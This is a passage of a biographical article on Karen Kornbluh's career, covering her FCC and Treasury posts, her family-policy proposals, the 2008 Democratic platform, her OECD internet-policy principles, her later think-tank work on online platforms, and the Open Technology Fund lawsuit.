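# Karen Kornbluh's career in economic, internet and AI policy

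## From economic forecasting to the FCC, the Treasury and Obama's Senate office (before 2009)

Karen Kornbluh (born 1963) is an American policy official and former diplomat who has worked on telecommunications, family policy, the internet and artificial intelligence. She served in the Clinton, Obama and Biden administrations, led policy work in Barack Obama's Senate office, and represented the United States at the OECD, a Paris-based organization of mostly rich democracies that compares policies and agrees on standards. Between government posts she worked at a data company and several think tanks. As of 2026 she teaches and writes on AI policy.

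Most of the posts in the table come from two biographies, both titled *Karen Kornbluh*. One is her faculty page at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA). ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, published the other while she was ambassador. Neither gives all the years, so some periods are approximate.

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| 1980s | Economist at Townsend-Greenspan, then strategy consultant |
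| Before November 1994 | Staff of Senator John Kerry and the Senate Commerce Committee |
| November 1994 to 1997 | Four posts at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |
| Between 1997 and January 2001 | Deputy chief of staff, US Treasury |
| Early 2000s | Fellow at New America; founder of its Work and Family Program |
| 2005 to 2008 | Policy director for Senator Obama |
| Summer 2008 | Principal author of the Democratic platform |
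| 2009 | Visiting fellow, Center for American Progress |
| August 2009 to June 2012 | US ambassador to the OECD |
| After 2012 | Executive vice president, Nielsen |
| From December 2014 | Member of the Broadcasting Board of Governors, which oversaw US international broadcasting |
| Mid-2010s | Senior fellow for digital policy, Council on Foreign Relations |
| From November 2018 | Head of the technology programme, German Marshall Fund |
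| Biden administration | Principal deputy US chief technology officer; director of the National AI Initiative Office |
| 2026 | Adjunct professor at Columbia; visiting fellow, Center for Democracy and Technology; senior adviser, Milken Institute |

### Forecasting, consulting and the Senate

Kornbluh studied economics and English at Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania and took a master's degree at Harvard's Kennedy School, in government and business according to Columbia SIPA. Her first job was forecasting industrial production at Townsend-Greenspan, the forecasting firm that Alan Greenspan left in 1987 to chair the Federal Reserve. She then advised American manufacturers on strategy at Telesis, a consulting firm.

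After consulting, she went to work for John Kerry, then a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, on the staff of the Commerce Committee and its telecommunications subcommittee. ITIF describes the job as economic policy adviser. The committee writes the laws that the FCC carries out, and in the early 1990s its members were already drafting bills to open telephone markets to competition. Her biographies do not mention her working on any particular bill.

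### Four posts at the FCC

In November 1994 Kornbluh joined the FCC, the independent agency that regulates telephone, broadcasting, cable and satellite services in the United States. She was a senior policy adviser in the Office of Plans and Policy, the agency's in-house economics and strategy unit, and worked on educational technology and children's television. In August 1996 the FCC set a guideline of three hours of educational children's programmes a week for television stations, and in May 1997 it created discounts on internet connections for schools and libraries. She had left the unit by May 1997, and it is unclear how much of either rule came from her work.

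She next became assistant chief of the International Bureau. According to her biographies, she led the talks on the first satellite agreement between the United States and Mexico and helped negotiate the Agreement on Basic Telecommunications at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The satellite agreement let satellites licensed in one country serve customers in the other.

The WTO agreement was the larger of the two. In the mid-1990s most countries still ran telephone service as a monopoly and kept foreign carriers out. Negotiators began talks in 1994, missed a deadline in April 1996 and finished on 15 February 1997 with commitments from 69 governments. Each government listed the services it would open to foreign competitors and when it would open them. Most also accepted a short "reference paper" requiring dominant carriers to connect their rivals' calls on fair, cost-based terms and regulators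 to be independent of the phone companies. A government that broke its commitments could face a complaint before a WTO panel. The US Trade Representative led for the United States, while the International Bureau supplied regulatory expertise and afterwards had to adapt the FCC's rules on foreign carriers to the agreement. Kornbluh therefore played a supporting role, and she changed jobs in the month the talks closed.

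Her new post was at the Office of Legislative and Intergovernmental Affairs, the FCC's link to Congress and to state and local governments. She seems to have started as acting director, since the agency titled its announcement *Karen Kornbluh Will Be Named Acting Director*. A directory entry from Reed Hundt's time as chairman, *Federal Communications Commission*, lists her as director without the "acting". Her term lasted nine months at most, because the agency released *Sheryl J. Wilkerson Named Director* (1997) on 6 November.

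Much of the FCC's work that year came from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the first thorough rewrite of American communications law since 1934. Until then the regional Bell companies, the local carriers created by the break-up of AT&T, had held near-monopolies on local calls, and a court decree had kept them out of long distance. The Act removed state and local barriers to competition. It required existing local carriers to connect with new rivals, lease them parts of their networks and sell them services wholesale. In return, a Bell company could offer long-distance service to its own local customers once the FCC found that it had met a 14-point checklist showing its local market was open. The Act also loosened the limits on how many radio and television stations one company could own and provided the legal basis for the school and library discounts.

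Congress gave the FCC six months to write the rules on connecting rival networks. State utility regulators then sued over who had the power to set the prices. Kornbluh was in charge of the FCC's relations with the states in July 1997, when a federal appeals court sided with the regulators. The Supreme Court reversed most of that ruling in 1999. Kornbluh's office would have had to explain the FCC's position to the regulators suing it and to the members of Congress who had written the law. Her biographies don't detail her advice.

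Her last FCC job was deputy chief of the Mass Media Bureau, which regulated radio and television stations. The FCC announced the appointment in a release, *Karen Kornbluh Named Deputy Bureau Chief, Mass Media Bureau*. Her responsibilities included digital television. In April 1997 the FCC had decided to lend each existing station a second channel for digital broadcasts while its analogue signal continued, so the bureau had to manage the changeover.

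The limited independent evidence for these years consistently supports her job titles. It does not show how much she shaped the results, because all four of her jobs were staff jobs and the FCC's commissioners vote on its rules.

She went from the FCC to the Treasury as deputy chief of staff, where she worked on e-commerce and international trade, among other subjects. Washington Monthly's *Karen Kornbluh*, a contributor's note from her think-tank years, places the post in the Clinton administration, so she held it sometime between 1997 and January 2001. The biographies don't give more precise dates.

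### The juggler family

After the Treasury, Kornbluh joined New America, a Washington think tank, as a technology policy fellow. She continued to write about technology for a while, and one of her articles for *Washington Monthly*, "Disconnect", blamed President George W. Bush and his FCC chairman, Michael Powell, for "killing the New Economy". But she became known there for her work on families. She founded the Work and Family Program and wrote "The Parent Gap" for *Washington Monthly* and "The Parent Trap" for the January/February 2003 issue of *The Atlantic Monthly*.

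Kornbluh used the term "juggler family" for a household that depends on the earnings of both parents, or of a single parent, and has nobody at home full-time. *Win-Win Flexibility*, a New America policy paper (Kornbluh, 2005), counted 70 percent of families with children as juggler families. The paper already calls her the programme's former director.

Kornbluh made the argument most fully in *Families Valued*, published in the journal *Democracy* in autumn 2006, when she was working for Obama. She went back to the 1930s, when Congress set up social insurance programmes such as Social Security pensions and unemployment insurance, which workers pay into and then draw on by right. The designers assumed a husband who worked "40 hours a week for 40 years" for one employer and a wife who stayed at home. That still described 70 percent of families in 1960, but by 2006 the proportions had reversed.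 Many of the rules had not changed, and she argued that they now penalised parents for looking after their children.

Her main example was the spousal benefit in Social Security. Since 1939 a married couple with one earner has received 150 percent of what a single worker with the same earnings would get. The extra goes to spouses, whether or not they have raised children, and it grows with the earner's wage. Kornbluh took her figures from Eugene Steuerle, a Social Security specialist at the Urban Institute. A single parent who earns $20,000 a year for 40 years pays about $50,000 in taxes and gets about $95,000 in lifetime benefits. Someone who never works or raises a child, but marries a person earning $100,000, pays nothing and gets about $250,000. Two-earner couples also get less than one-earner couples with the same total income. If each spouse earns $15,000, they collect about $177,000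 between them, while a couple with a single income of $30,000 pays the same taxes and collects $273,000.

She proposed gradually converting the spousal benefit into a flat-rate benefit for parents, with no change for current retirees. A divorcing couple would share both that benefit and the underlying pension.

She also wanted to change how Social Security averages a worker's earnings. The pension depends on the average of the 35 highest-earning years, so a person who works from 25 to 65 can miss five years without harm, but each further year at home lowers the average. Kornbluh proposed letting parents subtract up to ten years in which they had a child at home. If a mother earns a steady wage for 25 years and nothing in the rest, the existing rule includes ten zeros in her average, which comes to 25/35, or about 71 percent, of her wage. With ten years subtracted, the divisor falls to 25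 and her average equals her wage. Her pension would rise by less than that, because the formula replaces a larger share of low earnings than of high ones. In December 2004 the average monthly retirement benefit was $826 for women and $1,077 for men.

Kornbluh objected to the eligibility rules for unemployment insurance. Only 15 states paid benefits to people who quit for compelling family reasons, such as a move to night shifts when no child care was available, and 24 denied benefits to all part-time workers. The share of unemployed people from covered jobs who received benefits had fallen from 80 percent in 1947 to 38 percent in 1995. She wanted states to cover both groups and base eligibility on hours worked instead of wages.

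All of this repaired old programmes. The new one, which she called Family Insurance, had three parts:

- partial replacement of wages, up to a cap, for workers who take family or medical leave or go part-time instead;
- a credit, larger for poorer families, towards buying into the health plan for federal employees;
- "Parent Accounts" for health, child-care and education costs, with government matching payments that shrink as income rises.

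Kornbluh's claim in *The joy of flex* that working Americans have "a dwindling amount of time" to spend with their families looks like the weakest premise in her writing on working hours. Time-use research suggests the opposite. According to figures from the historian Stephanie Coontz, reported in The American Prospect, married mothers spent 20 percent more time with their children in 2000 than in 1965, and married fathers more than twice as much, though single mothers were under more strain. The New York Times' *Married and Single Parents Spending More Time With Children, Study Finds* (2006) attributed the increase to later births, smaller and richer families and higher expectations of parents. Neither piece was a reply to Kornbluh. Her case for insuring parents against lost income still stands, since it depends on earnings and benefit rules, but her claim about lost family time needs more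 support than she gave it.

The more serious objection is cost, to the government and to employers. In *The New Family Values Agenda* (2010), a law-review article, Kornbluh and the consultant Rachel Homer acknowledged that many people see child care, flexible hours and paid leave as a large federal bill, a burden on business, or both. On the public cost, they replied that Americans already pay. Social insurance took almost 70 percent of federal spending outside defence, and its cost was rising, yet it no longer gave families the security it once had. They added that American family benefits came to 1.3 percent of national income, compared with an average of 2.3 percent in industrial countries.

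This works fairly well for the parental benefit, which would replace something that already exists, but less well for Family Insurance, which would be new spending. In 2006 Kornbluh had proposed funding it from general revenue and a payroll tax that would start at a higher wage and have no upper limit, but she gave no total cost.

Kornbluh had better evidence, from abroad, about the burden on employers. A British law of 2003 gave parents of young children the right to request different hours, though employers could refuse on a long list of business grounds. She reported that in the first year about 800,000 parents, almost a quarter of those eligible, changed their hours, and employers granted 86 percent of requests in full or in part. German employers, under a stronger law, turned down fewer than 5 percent. She also pointed out that workers in those countries have access to health care whether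 they work full-time or part-time, which limits the comparison. American firms buy health insurance for much of their staff, so a switch to shorter hours raises a question of cost that British employers don't face.

### Obama's policy director and the 2008 platform

Obama hired Kornbluh after his election to the Senate in 2004, and commentators took it as a sign that he wanted an unusually strong staff for a newcomer. According to ITIF, she was his policy director from 2005 to 2008. After the presidential election, CNN called her "Obama's brain". She declined the label in the interview *Bonnie Erbe Interviews Karen Kornbluh, 'Obama's Brain'*. She also described one of his campaign proposals there as a right to talk to one's employer about flexible work, similar to the British law she had written about in 2005. The resemblance suggests that her research reached the campaign, though the description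 of the proposal is her own.

Her part in the 2008 Democratic platform is better documented. A platform is the statement of aims that a party adopts at its presidential convention, and it does not bind the candidates, as Ballotpedia's *The Democratic Party Platform, 2008* notes. ITIF's biography says she "authored" it, and Milken Institute's *Karen Kornbluh* calls her "the author of his 2008 platform". The Nation's *Democratic Platform Should Commit to Real Reform*, published that August, supports a slightly smaller claim, that the Democratic National Committee had designated her "Principal Author" while she was on leave from the Senate office. The left-wing magazine mentioned her role while complaining that the nominee's campaign would do the real writing.

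On the first weekend of August, a 20-member drafting committee met in Cleveland to review the 44-page draft platform, which Associated Press' *Democrats refine party platform in Cleveland* described as "principally written by" Kornbluh. She told the agency that the draft combined material from Obama and from Hillary Clinton, whom he had beaten for the nomination. The committee changed the health-care language, and KFF Health News' *Democrats Draft Health Elements of Party Platform* traced some of the changes to Clinton's recommendations.

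A week later the full committee of 186 members considered the draft platform in Pittsburgh. Activists who wanted a government-run health insurance system had collected signatures from almost 500 convention delegates, which forced a negotiation. They won a commitment that every American be "guaranteed" affordable, comprehensive care, although the Obama campaign had wanted to avoid talk of guarantees, according to The Nation's *Platform Fight*. The platform left out Clinton's requirement that everyone carry health insurance, and the committee refused to discuss her supporters' amendment against caucuses, the local meetings at which Obama had outmanoeuvred her. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton loyalists fail in bid to end caucuses* (2008) described Obama as having the greatest influence over the text, though a co-chair of the committee, Patricia Madrid, denied that he effectively controlled it.

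Kornbluh gave a smoother account when she presented the platform at New America on 15 August. Broadband Breakfast's *A First Look at the Democratic Party Platform* reports that she described a cordial process shared equally by the two senators' advisers. That is hard to reconcile with what happened to the insurance requirement. She was more candid in her interview with Erbe, where she said she "wrote the Democratic platform" and described giving way on one group's wording in exchange for concessions elsewhere.

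The title page of the Democratic National Convention Committee's *Renewing America's Promise* (2008) names the committee's three chairs but no drafter. The text, however, shows Kornbluh's influence. The section on families begins with Americans who "once worked 40 hours a week for 40 years for a single employer", nearly the phrase she had used in an article in *Democracy* two years before. It then repeats her argument that New Deal-era policies have not kept up with working parents, and calls for "policies that truly value families", which echoes the article's title.

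The pledges were more modest than the article's proposals. The platform promised to extend family leave to millions more workers and to work with the states to make it paid, to let every worker earn up to seven paid sick days a year, and to close gaps in unemployment insurance. It would encourage employers to offer flexible hours but not require them to consider requests. The retirement section defended Social Security against privatisation but left out her most detailed proposals, which were a parental benefit and an allowance for years spent raising children.

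The convention adopted the platform in Denver on 25 August 2008, but the financial crisis overtook it within weeks. After the election, Erbe asked Kornbluh how the recession would affect paid leave and sick days. Kornbluh said Obama remained committed to them, but that "everything has changed" about the timing and what Congress could manage.

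## Ambassador to the OECD and the internet policy principles (2009–2012)

On 25 June 2009 the White House's *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts* (2009) named Kornbluh as the president's choice for US ambassador to the OECD. She testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 July. The Congressional Record (2009) lists her among dozens of nominees whom the Senate confirmed on 7 August, its last day of business before the summer recess. The German Marshall Fund (GMF), where she later worked, describes the confirmation as unanimous. This is probably right, but it is not a special distinction, because the Senate usually approves such batches without a recorded vote.

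She took up the post that month and left in June 2012. The State Department's *Representatives of the U.S.A. to the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development* lists her term as 2009 to 2012, though it misspells her name as "Kornblum". A career diplomat took charge of the mission in June 2012, according to the State Department's *Jeri Schaeffer Guthrie-Corn*. A 2020 court complaint wrongly dates the end of Kornbluh's term to 2014, the year the next ambassador, Daniel Yohannes, arrived.

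### How the OECD works

The OECD had 34 member governments by mid-2011. Each has a seat on its Council, which decides by consensus, so one government can block a text. Officials from national ministries meet in specialist committees, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, supplies research and statistics.

According to the OECD, its Council's Decisions are legally binding on all members except those that abstain, while its Recommendations are not legally binding. The organization has no sanctions for a government that ignores either, as Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) points out. It relies on peer pressure by publishing comparisons of its members' performance, and governments that lag behind have to explain themselves to the others.

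In a speech in Washington in December 2010, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Internet Policymaking* (2010), Kornbluh acknowledged that the OECD was the wrong place to go for a treaty enforceable with sanctions, but said it was very good at "naming and shaming". Her example was a blacklist of countries that did not share tax information. By her count, governments had signed about 600 tax treaties in the year and a half since the OECD published it. Tax havens were also under pressure from G20 leaders, who threatened them with sanctions on the day the list came out, in April 2009.

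Kornbluh said American steel executives had told her that OECD talks had changed how their Chinese counterparts spoke about the industry. Steelworkers had also filed a trade complaint in Washington, and she acknowledged that the threat of sanctions "certainly helps conversations".

A US ambassador to the OECD can propose a meeting, bargain over the wording of an agreement and withhold American consent. The United States also pays "a lot of the bills", as Kornbluh reminded the audience, which gives its proposals weight. She could not outvote other members, give orders to the Secretariat or make Congress follow what she agreed to. She spoke for her government and shared the negotiating with specialists from US agencies.

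In her testimony to the Senate committee, *Statement of Karen F. Kornbluh*, Kornbluh (2009) mentioned plans for clean energy, development aid, investment, women's economic empowerment and closer ties with emerging economies, but not for internet policy.

### The case for internet principles

By December 2010 the Obama administration had proposed a high-level OECD meeting on the internet for the following June. Kornbluh's argument for it went back to the 1990s, when she worked on telecommunications trade at the FCC. At that time the United States and Europe settled on similar, fairly light rules for the internet. The rules mostly avoided making intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content, responsible for policing it. A video site that was legally liable for every upload would have to screen them all or stop accepting uploads from the public.

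She thought this consensus was weakening. An Italian court had convicted three Google executives over a video that a user posted. (Kornbluh said they had gone to jail, but the court suspended their sentences.) German courts had ordered online marketplaces to watch for counterfeit goods. German privacy regulators wanted the European Union to reconsider Safe Harbor, which let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they followed a set of privacy principles. China was censoring websites and sometimes blocking American e-commerce platforms. Kornbluh feared that intermediaries would end up complying with the strictest rules they faced anywhere, at the expense of legitimate businesses.

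Kornbluh also had a tactical reason to prefer the OECD. China was a partner of the organization but not a member, so Chinese officials could join the discussions but not veto the result. The OECD's economic remit also shaped her argument. When a questioner objected that she was leaving out human rights, she replied that free expression was central to the project, but that she would present it as something countries needed if they wanted growth and innovation. She wanted principles that were "a little bit apple pie" but still specific enough to be meaningful.

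### The communiqué of June 2011

The meeting took place in Paris on 28 and 29 June 2011. Its participants included Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. The meeting produced the OECD's *Communiqué on Principles for Internet Policy-Making* (2011), which lists 14 principles and explains each in a paragraph. The OECD's members agreed to it, as did its business and technical advisory committees and Egypt, whose previous government had cut off the country's internet during the protests that January.

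On the free flow of information, the parties agreed to make their different laws more compatible and to respect fundamental rights. In the same paragraph they called for better protection of personal data, children, consumers and intellectual property, but they did not set a test for when such protection goes too far. Under a separate principle, they agreed to minimise barriers to storing and using data across borders, as long as companies had suitable privacy and security measures.

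The privacy principle called for mutual recognition. Countries would base their rules on shared principles, such as the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, and recognise foreign laws that achieve the same objectives. This suited the United States, which had no general privacy statute and relied on Safe Harbor for data from Europe. The security principle favoured market-driven standards and new research, and warned against using security as a pretext for protectionism.

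The principle on intermediaries has the most qualifications. The parties endorsed limits on liability as "fundamental", particularly for third-party content, but added that governments may bring interested parties together to work out when intermediaries could "assist rights holders in enforcing their rights or reduce illegal content". Any such arrangement should keep burdens low and respect fair process, and governments should assess its costs and compatibility with fundamental rights.

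### Civil society withholds its endorsement

The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), a coalition of more than 80 groups with a formal advisory role at the OECD, refused to endorse the communiqué. Its members had negotiated over the draft for two weeks and agreed with much of it. In a statement of 28 June, CSISAC (2011) objected mainly to the wording on copyright and intermediaries.

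CSISAC objected to the word "lawful" in the communiqué's promise of access to lawful content. It wanted courts to decide what was lawful, and feared that network operators would otherwise start filtering traffic. It also objected to a line recommending "lawful steps to address and deter infringement", in a passage on voluntary cooperation by companies. CSISAC thought this would encourage internet providers to block content or adopt "three strikes" schemes, which disconnect people after repeated accusations of piracy. France had passed such a law in 2009. CSISAC similarly complained that the sentence about assisting rights holders could make an intermediary's legal protection depend on its willingness to police users.

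Governments reopened the draft on 28 June, and CSISAC thanked them the next day. They changed some wording on cybersecurity but kept all the disputed phrases on lawful content, lawful steps and rights holders. CSISAC correctly counted seven uses of "intellectual property" in the communiqué and none of "fair use" or "public domain". Outside the coalition, Ermert (2011), in *OECD Holds Ground On Strong IP Internet Policy Principles*, also described the text as slanted toward enforcement, and reported that this surprised some people, who had thought the OECD was fairly neutral on the subject.

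The published communiqué still describes "governments, private sector stakeholders and civil society" as agreeing to the principles. In *Agreement Reached on Internet Policymaking Principles* (2011), published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 1 July, Kornbluh and Daniel Weitzner, a White House technology official, acknowledged that the civil society groups had not supported the final text. They promised to seek common ground on how governments would interpret and carry out the principles.

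They attributed the refusal mainly to copyright. This was accurate but incomplete, as CSISAC had also complained about privacy, last-minute changes and the absence of net neutrality, the rule that providers should treat all traffic alike. Their post highlighted eight of the 14 principles and left out the one on enforcement. The same two officials did not mention the refusal in an op-ed for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

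CSISAC's reading of the communiqué was pessimistic, since the text does not require anyone to filter traffic or disconnect users, and its safeguards would be grounds for opposing the cruder schemes. But the coalition was right to worry about the wording. The OECD's influence comes from governments citing its texts, and a government that wanted companies to police copyright could have cited this one.

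### The Council's Recommendation

On 13 December 2011 the Council adopted the principles as a formal Recommendation. The published version lists the 14 principles by title only and says that members should "take account of" them when making internet policy. The communiqué is included as an annex "for information purposes". CSISAC welcomed the Recommendation, especially its commitment to include civil society in later decisions. Business also welcomed it, according to USCIB's *Business Welcomes OECD Internet Principles*.

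The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had opposed the communiqué, praised the OECD for keeping the problematic parts out of the Recommendation. That praise was a little generous. The Council recommended the principles "as explained in the Communiqué", so readers still have to consult the disputed paragraph to learn what "limit Internet intermediary liability" means. But the change removed the copyright language from the main text, which was enough to win over the critics.

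EFF was also fighting two copyright bills in Congress, SOPA and PIPA, which would have required some intermediaries to help cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. The United States had thus promoted a principle of limited liability abroad while its own legislators considered new duties for intermediaries. Congress shelved both bills in January 2012 after mass protests online.

### The "first global" principles

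GMF's biography says Kornbluh "spearheaded the first global internet policymaking principles". Her leading role is reasonably well supported. The meeting was an American initiative, and the Benton Institute's *Principles of Internet Governance*, a January 2012 event notice, says she led the US effort. Weitzner and Commerce Department officials also worked on it.

The word "global" is harder to defend, because the agreement covered only the OECD's members and Egypt. Brazil, China, India and Russia did not belong to the organization, and Kornbluh had counted China's lack of a veto as an advantage. The Council invited other countries to adhere to the Recommendation, but that did not make the agreement global.

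It would be safer to describe the principles as the first broad set on internet policymaking that the OECD's members agreed to as a group, since others had adopted internet principles earlier. More than 170 governments took part in United Nations summits in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, where they adopted principles on internet governance. Brazil's internet steering committee issued its own list in 2009. The leaders of the G8 countries agreed on internet principles in May 2011, a month before the Paris meeting, and E Pluribus Unum's *G8* quotes their commitments to openness and to action against copyright infringement.

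### What became of the principles

The OECD almost immediately added the Recommendation to its criteria for judging candidate members, according to the Benton Institute's *OECD Calls on Members to Defend Internet Freedoms*. This gives governments that want to join a reason to comply that existing members lack. The OECD Council later cited the principles in a Recommendation on digital security.

The US government claimed a wider influence for the principles. In June 2014, American officials met foreign governments in Paris to mark the principles' third anniversary. *Working with Our Global Partners to Advance an Open Internet* (2014), by the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that handles internet policy, argued that their influence had been "on full display" two months earlier at NETmundial, an internet governance conference in Brazil. The statement adopted there repeated many of the same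 ideas. But the NTIA also wrote that Brazil's earlier principles had inspired the OECD's. If so, a Brazilian conference could have arrived at similar language without the OECD.

None of this is evidence that a government changed a law because of the principles. They became a text for diplomats and later negotiators to cite, which is roughly what Kornbluh had told her audience in 2010 to expect from the OECD. She returned to the duties of intermediaries in her later proposals on online platforms.

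### The Gender Initiative and other work

The OECD's Gender Initiative, which examined the gaps between men and women in education, employment and entrepreneurship, was closer to her earlier writing on juggler families. Segal wrote in *Karen Kornbluh Joins Net Politics* that Kornbluh worked with Hillary Clinton, by then secretary of state, to launch it and a women's business forum for the Middle East and North Africa. Kornbluh's 2009 testimony shows that she had the subject in mind before she arrived at the OECD, but not how much she contributed to the initiative.

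The OECD presented a report on women's economic empowerment at its ministerial meeting in May 2012. A year later, after Kornbluh had left, the Council adopted a Recommendation on gender equality in the same three fields. Nicola Clark profiled her for The New York Times in June 2012, the month she left, under the headline "Fighting for Economic Equality".

Segal also credits her with efforts to extend the OECD's reach to emerging economies. She supported that work, but it had begun before she became ambassador. In her testimony, Kornbluh described closer ties with Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa as an existing programme, and expected Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia to join the following year. All four joined in 2010, after accession talks that the OECD had opened in 2007. GMF also says she led the effort to give the public open access to OECD data, but that claim lacks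 similar support outside her biographies.

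## Nielsen, think tanks and the Open Technology Fund lawsuit (2012–2024)

After leaving Paris in June 2012, Kornbluh joined Nielsen, a company best known for measuring television audiences, as executive vice president for external affairs. She was responsible for public policy worldwide, privacy strategy and corporate social responsibility, according to her profile at the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which funds or runs American international broadcasting. Privacy rules affected Nielsen's business because it sold data on what people watched and bought. The German Marshall Fund credits her with launching the Nielsen Foundation.

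In December 2014 the Senate confirmed Kornbluh to the Broadcasting Board of Governors, the bipartisan board that then ran the U.S. government's international broadcasting agency. This part-time post later led to the Open Technology Fund lawsuit.

After Nielsen, Kornbluh became senior fellow for digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. Her article "The Internet's Lost Promise", in the September/October 2018 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, is typical of her work there. She argued that the light regulation of the 1990s, which she had defended at the OECD, had not kept up with the internet. In her view, a few large platforms now dominated it, and foreign governments and extremists had learned to exploit them. She wanted the United States to lead again in setting rules.

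### A roadmap for online platforms

In November 2018 Kornbluh took over the technology programme at GMF, where she led the Digital Innovation and Democracy Initiative. She and Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, published the initiative's roadmap, *Safeguarding Digital Democracy*, in March 2020. They wanted to extend offline protections, such as campaign-finance and consumer law, to the internet.

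Political advertising was the clearest case. American television stations have to identify the sponsors of campaign adverts and keep a public file of the political airtime they sell. In 2020 no federal law required platforms to keep a similar file. Kornbluh and Goodman supported requiring one, and they also wanted platforms to verify who was paying for the adverts, much as banks have to verify their customers' identities. Without such a check, a disclosure may name only a front group.

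They also proposed a "PBS of the internet", named after the American public television network. A charge on online advertising revenue would pay for local journalism and other civic information, since platforms had taken much of the advertising that used to support newspapers. But a news organization that depends on public money needs protection from the politicians who supply it, and Kornbluh soon found that this protection could be weak.

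### Engagement with deceptive sites on Facebook

In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, Kornbluh, Adrienne Goldstein and Eli Weiner published a GMF study of how Facebook users responded to unreliable news sites. They used site ratings from NewsGuard, whose journalists score news outlets on nine criteria, and counts of likes, comments and shares from the analytics firm NewsWhip. They sorted the deceptive sites into "false content producers," which repeatedly published demonstrably false claims, and "manipulators," which presented information irresponsibly, for instance by distorting facts to support an argument.

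Between the third quarter of 2016 and the third quarter of 2020, interactions with articles from false content producers rose by 102 percent, and interactions with those from manipulators rose by 293 percent. The combined increase was 242 percent. Ten sites accounted for 62 percent of the interactions.

Facebook objected that engagement does not capture what most people see. The criticism is fair because most people who read a post neither like it nor share it, and only Facebook had the full figures for views. Engagement data also can't show whether readers believed an article, since an angry comment counts as much as an approving one. Because NewsGuard rates whole sites, engagement with an accurate story on a manipulator's site counted as engagement with a deceptive outlet.

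The study is good evidence that these sites had a larger active following on Facebook in 2020 than in 2016. It doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm caused the growth, or that misinformation made up a larger share of what the average user saw.

### The Senate hearing on extremism

Kornbluh testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 28 October 2021, at a hearing on how social media amplifies domestic extremism. She argued that platforms' design helps extremists reach people who would not otherwise find them, and that the companies could not be left to fix this themselves.

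Most extremist speech is legal in the United States, so a government that presses companies to remove it may be getting around the First Amendment. Kornbluh's answer to this problem, in the roadmap as well, was to regulate the companies' practices without letting officials decide which posts stay up. Platforms would have to disclose more about how they operate and give outside researchers the data to check those disclosures.

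That approach avoids the crudest form of censorship, but her proposals are still subject to the First Amendment. In December 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from applying its disclosure law for online political adverts to newspapers' websites. The Supreme Court created a larger difficulty in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) by treating a platform's choices about which posts to display as its own expression, at least when the platform is applying its own content standards. Disclosure rules remain easier to defend than rules on what a feed may recommend, so Kornbluh's case was strongest where she asked only for disclosure.

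### Four boards and a new chief executive

Kornbluh and the other members of the Broadcasting Board of Governors also served as directors of three private nonprofit broadcasters that the agency funded: Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Radio Free Asia and the Middle East Broadcasting Networks. The agency took the name USAGM in 2018. In September 2019 several governors joined the board of a fourth nonprofit, the Open Technology Fund, which had started in 2012 as a programme of Radio Free Asia.

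The fund supports tools that counter online censorship and surveillance. More than two billion people use technology it has backed, including the messaging app Signal and the Tor browser, according to VOA's *DC Court Rules in Dispute Over Open Technology Fund Board*. The organization was small, with a budget of $20 million and a staff of 11.

Congress had tried to keep politicians out of the newsrooms with the firewall, a rule in a 1994 law that requires the agency to respect the "professional independence and integrity" of the organizations it funds. But in December 2016 Congress transferred the governors' powers to a single chief executive appointed by the president and left the governors as advisers. President Obama signed the change and praised it as more efficient.

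Donald Trump was the first president to choose a chief executive under the new law. He nominated Michael Pack, a conservative filmmaker, and complained publicly that Voice of America, the government's broadcaster, was "disgusting" toward the United States. The Senate confirmed Pack by 53 votes to 38 on 4 June 2020. Kornbluh's term as a governor ended on 8 June, the day Pack took office, but she remained a director of the four nonprofits.

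On 17 June Pack removed the heads and directors of all four. He put the same six people on every board: himself, four other Trump administration officials and a lawyer from Liberty Counsel Action, a conservative advocacy group. The next day he dismissed the Open Technology Fund's president, Laura Cunningham. Two Republicans in Congress, Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marsha Blackburn, joined Democrats in expressing concern.

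### Open Technology Fund v. Pack

The fund sued on 23 June with Kornbluh and three other dismissed directors: Ryan Crocker, a former ambassador to Iraq and Afghanistan; Michael Kempner, a public relations executive; and Ben Scott, a technology policy specialist. Kornbluh, Crocker and Kempner had sat on all four boards, and Scott only on the fund's. The Open Technology Fund's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2020) made two main arguments.

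The first was that Pack had no authority over the fund. The broadcasting law let him appoint and dismiss the directors of the three broadcasters, and of any other organization "authorized under this chapter". The law did not mention the Open Technology Fund, which was privately incorporated. Pack answered that "authorized under this chapter" covered every organization the law let him give grants to.

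The two sides also disagreed about the fund's bylaws, which said that the board elects its own members, "or as may be authorized by" the broadcasting law. Pack thought this exception confirmed his authority, while the plaintiffs thought it gave him none because the law itself gave him no power over the fund.

The plaintiffs' second argument, about the firewall, covered all four organizations. They accepted that Pack could replace the broadcasters' directors and even appoint some government officials to the boards, but argued that a board with a majority of federal officials was no longer independent. Pack relied on the power to hire and fire that Congress had given him in 2016.

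On 2 July Beryl Howell, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, refused to block the dismissals. To win an order before trial, the plaintiffs had to show that they would probably succeed, that they would otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured them. Howell agreed with their reading of the statute in *Open Technology Fund v. Pack* (2020). She observed that under Pack's reading, any organization that accepted even a small grant from the agency would lose control of its board.

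Howell called the plaintiffs' reading "plausible" but ruled against them, concluding from the fund's own documents that it had consented to Pack's control. Its grant agreement required bylaws under which the board "may consist of some or all of the current members of the USAGM". The bylaws also closely resembled those of Radio Free Europe, which everyone agreed gave Pack control.

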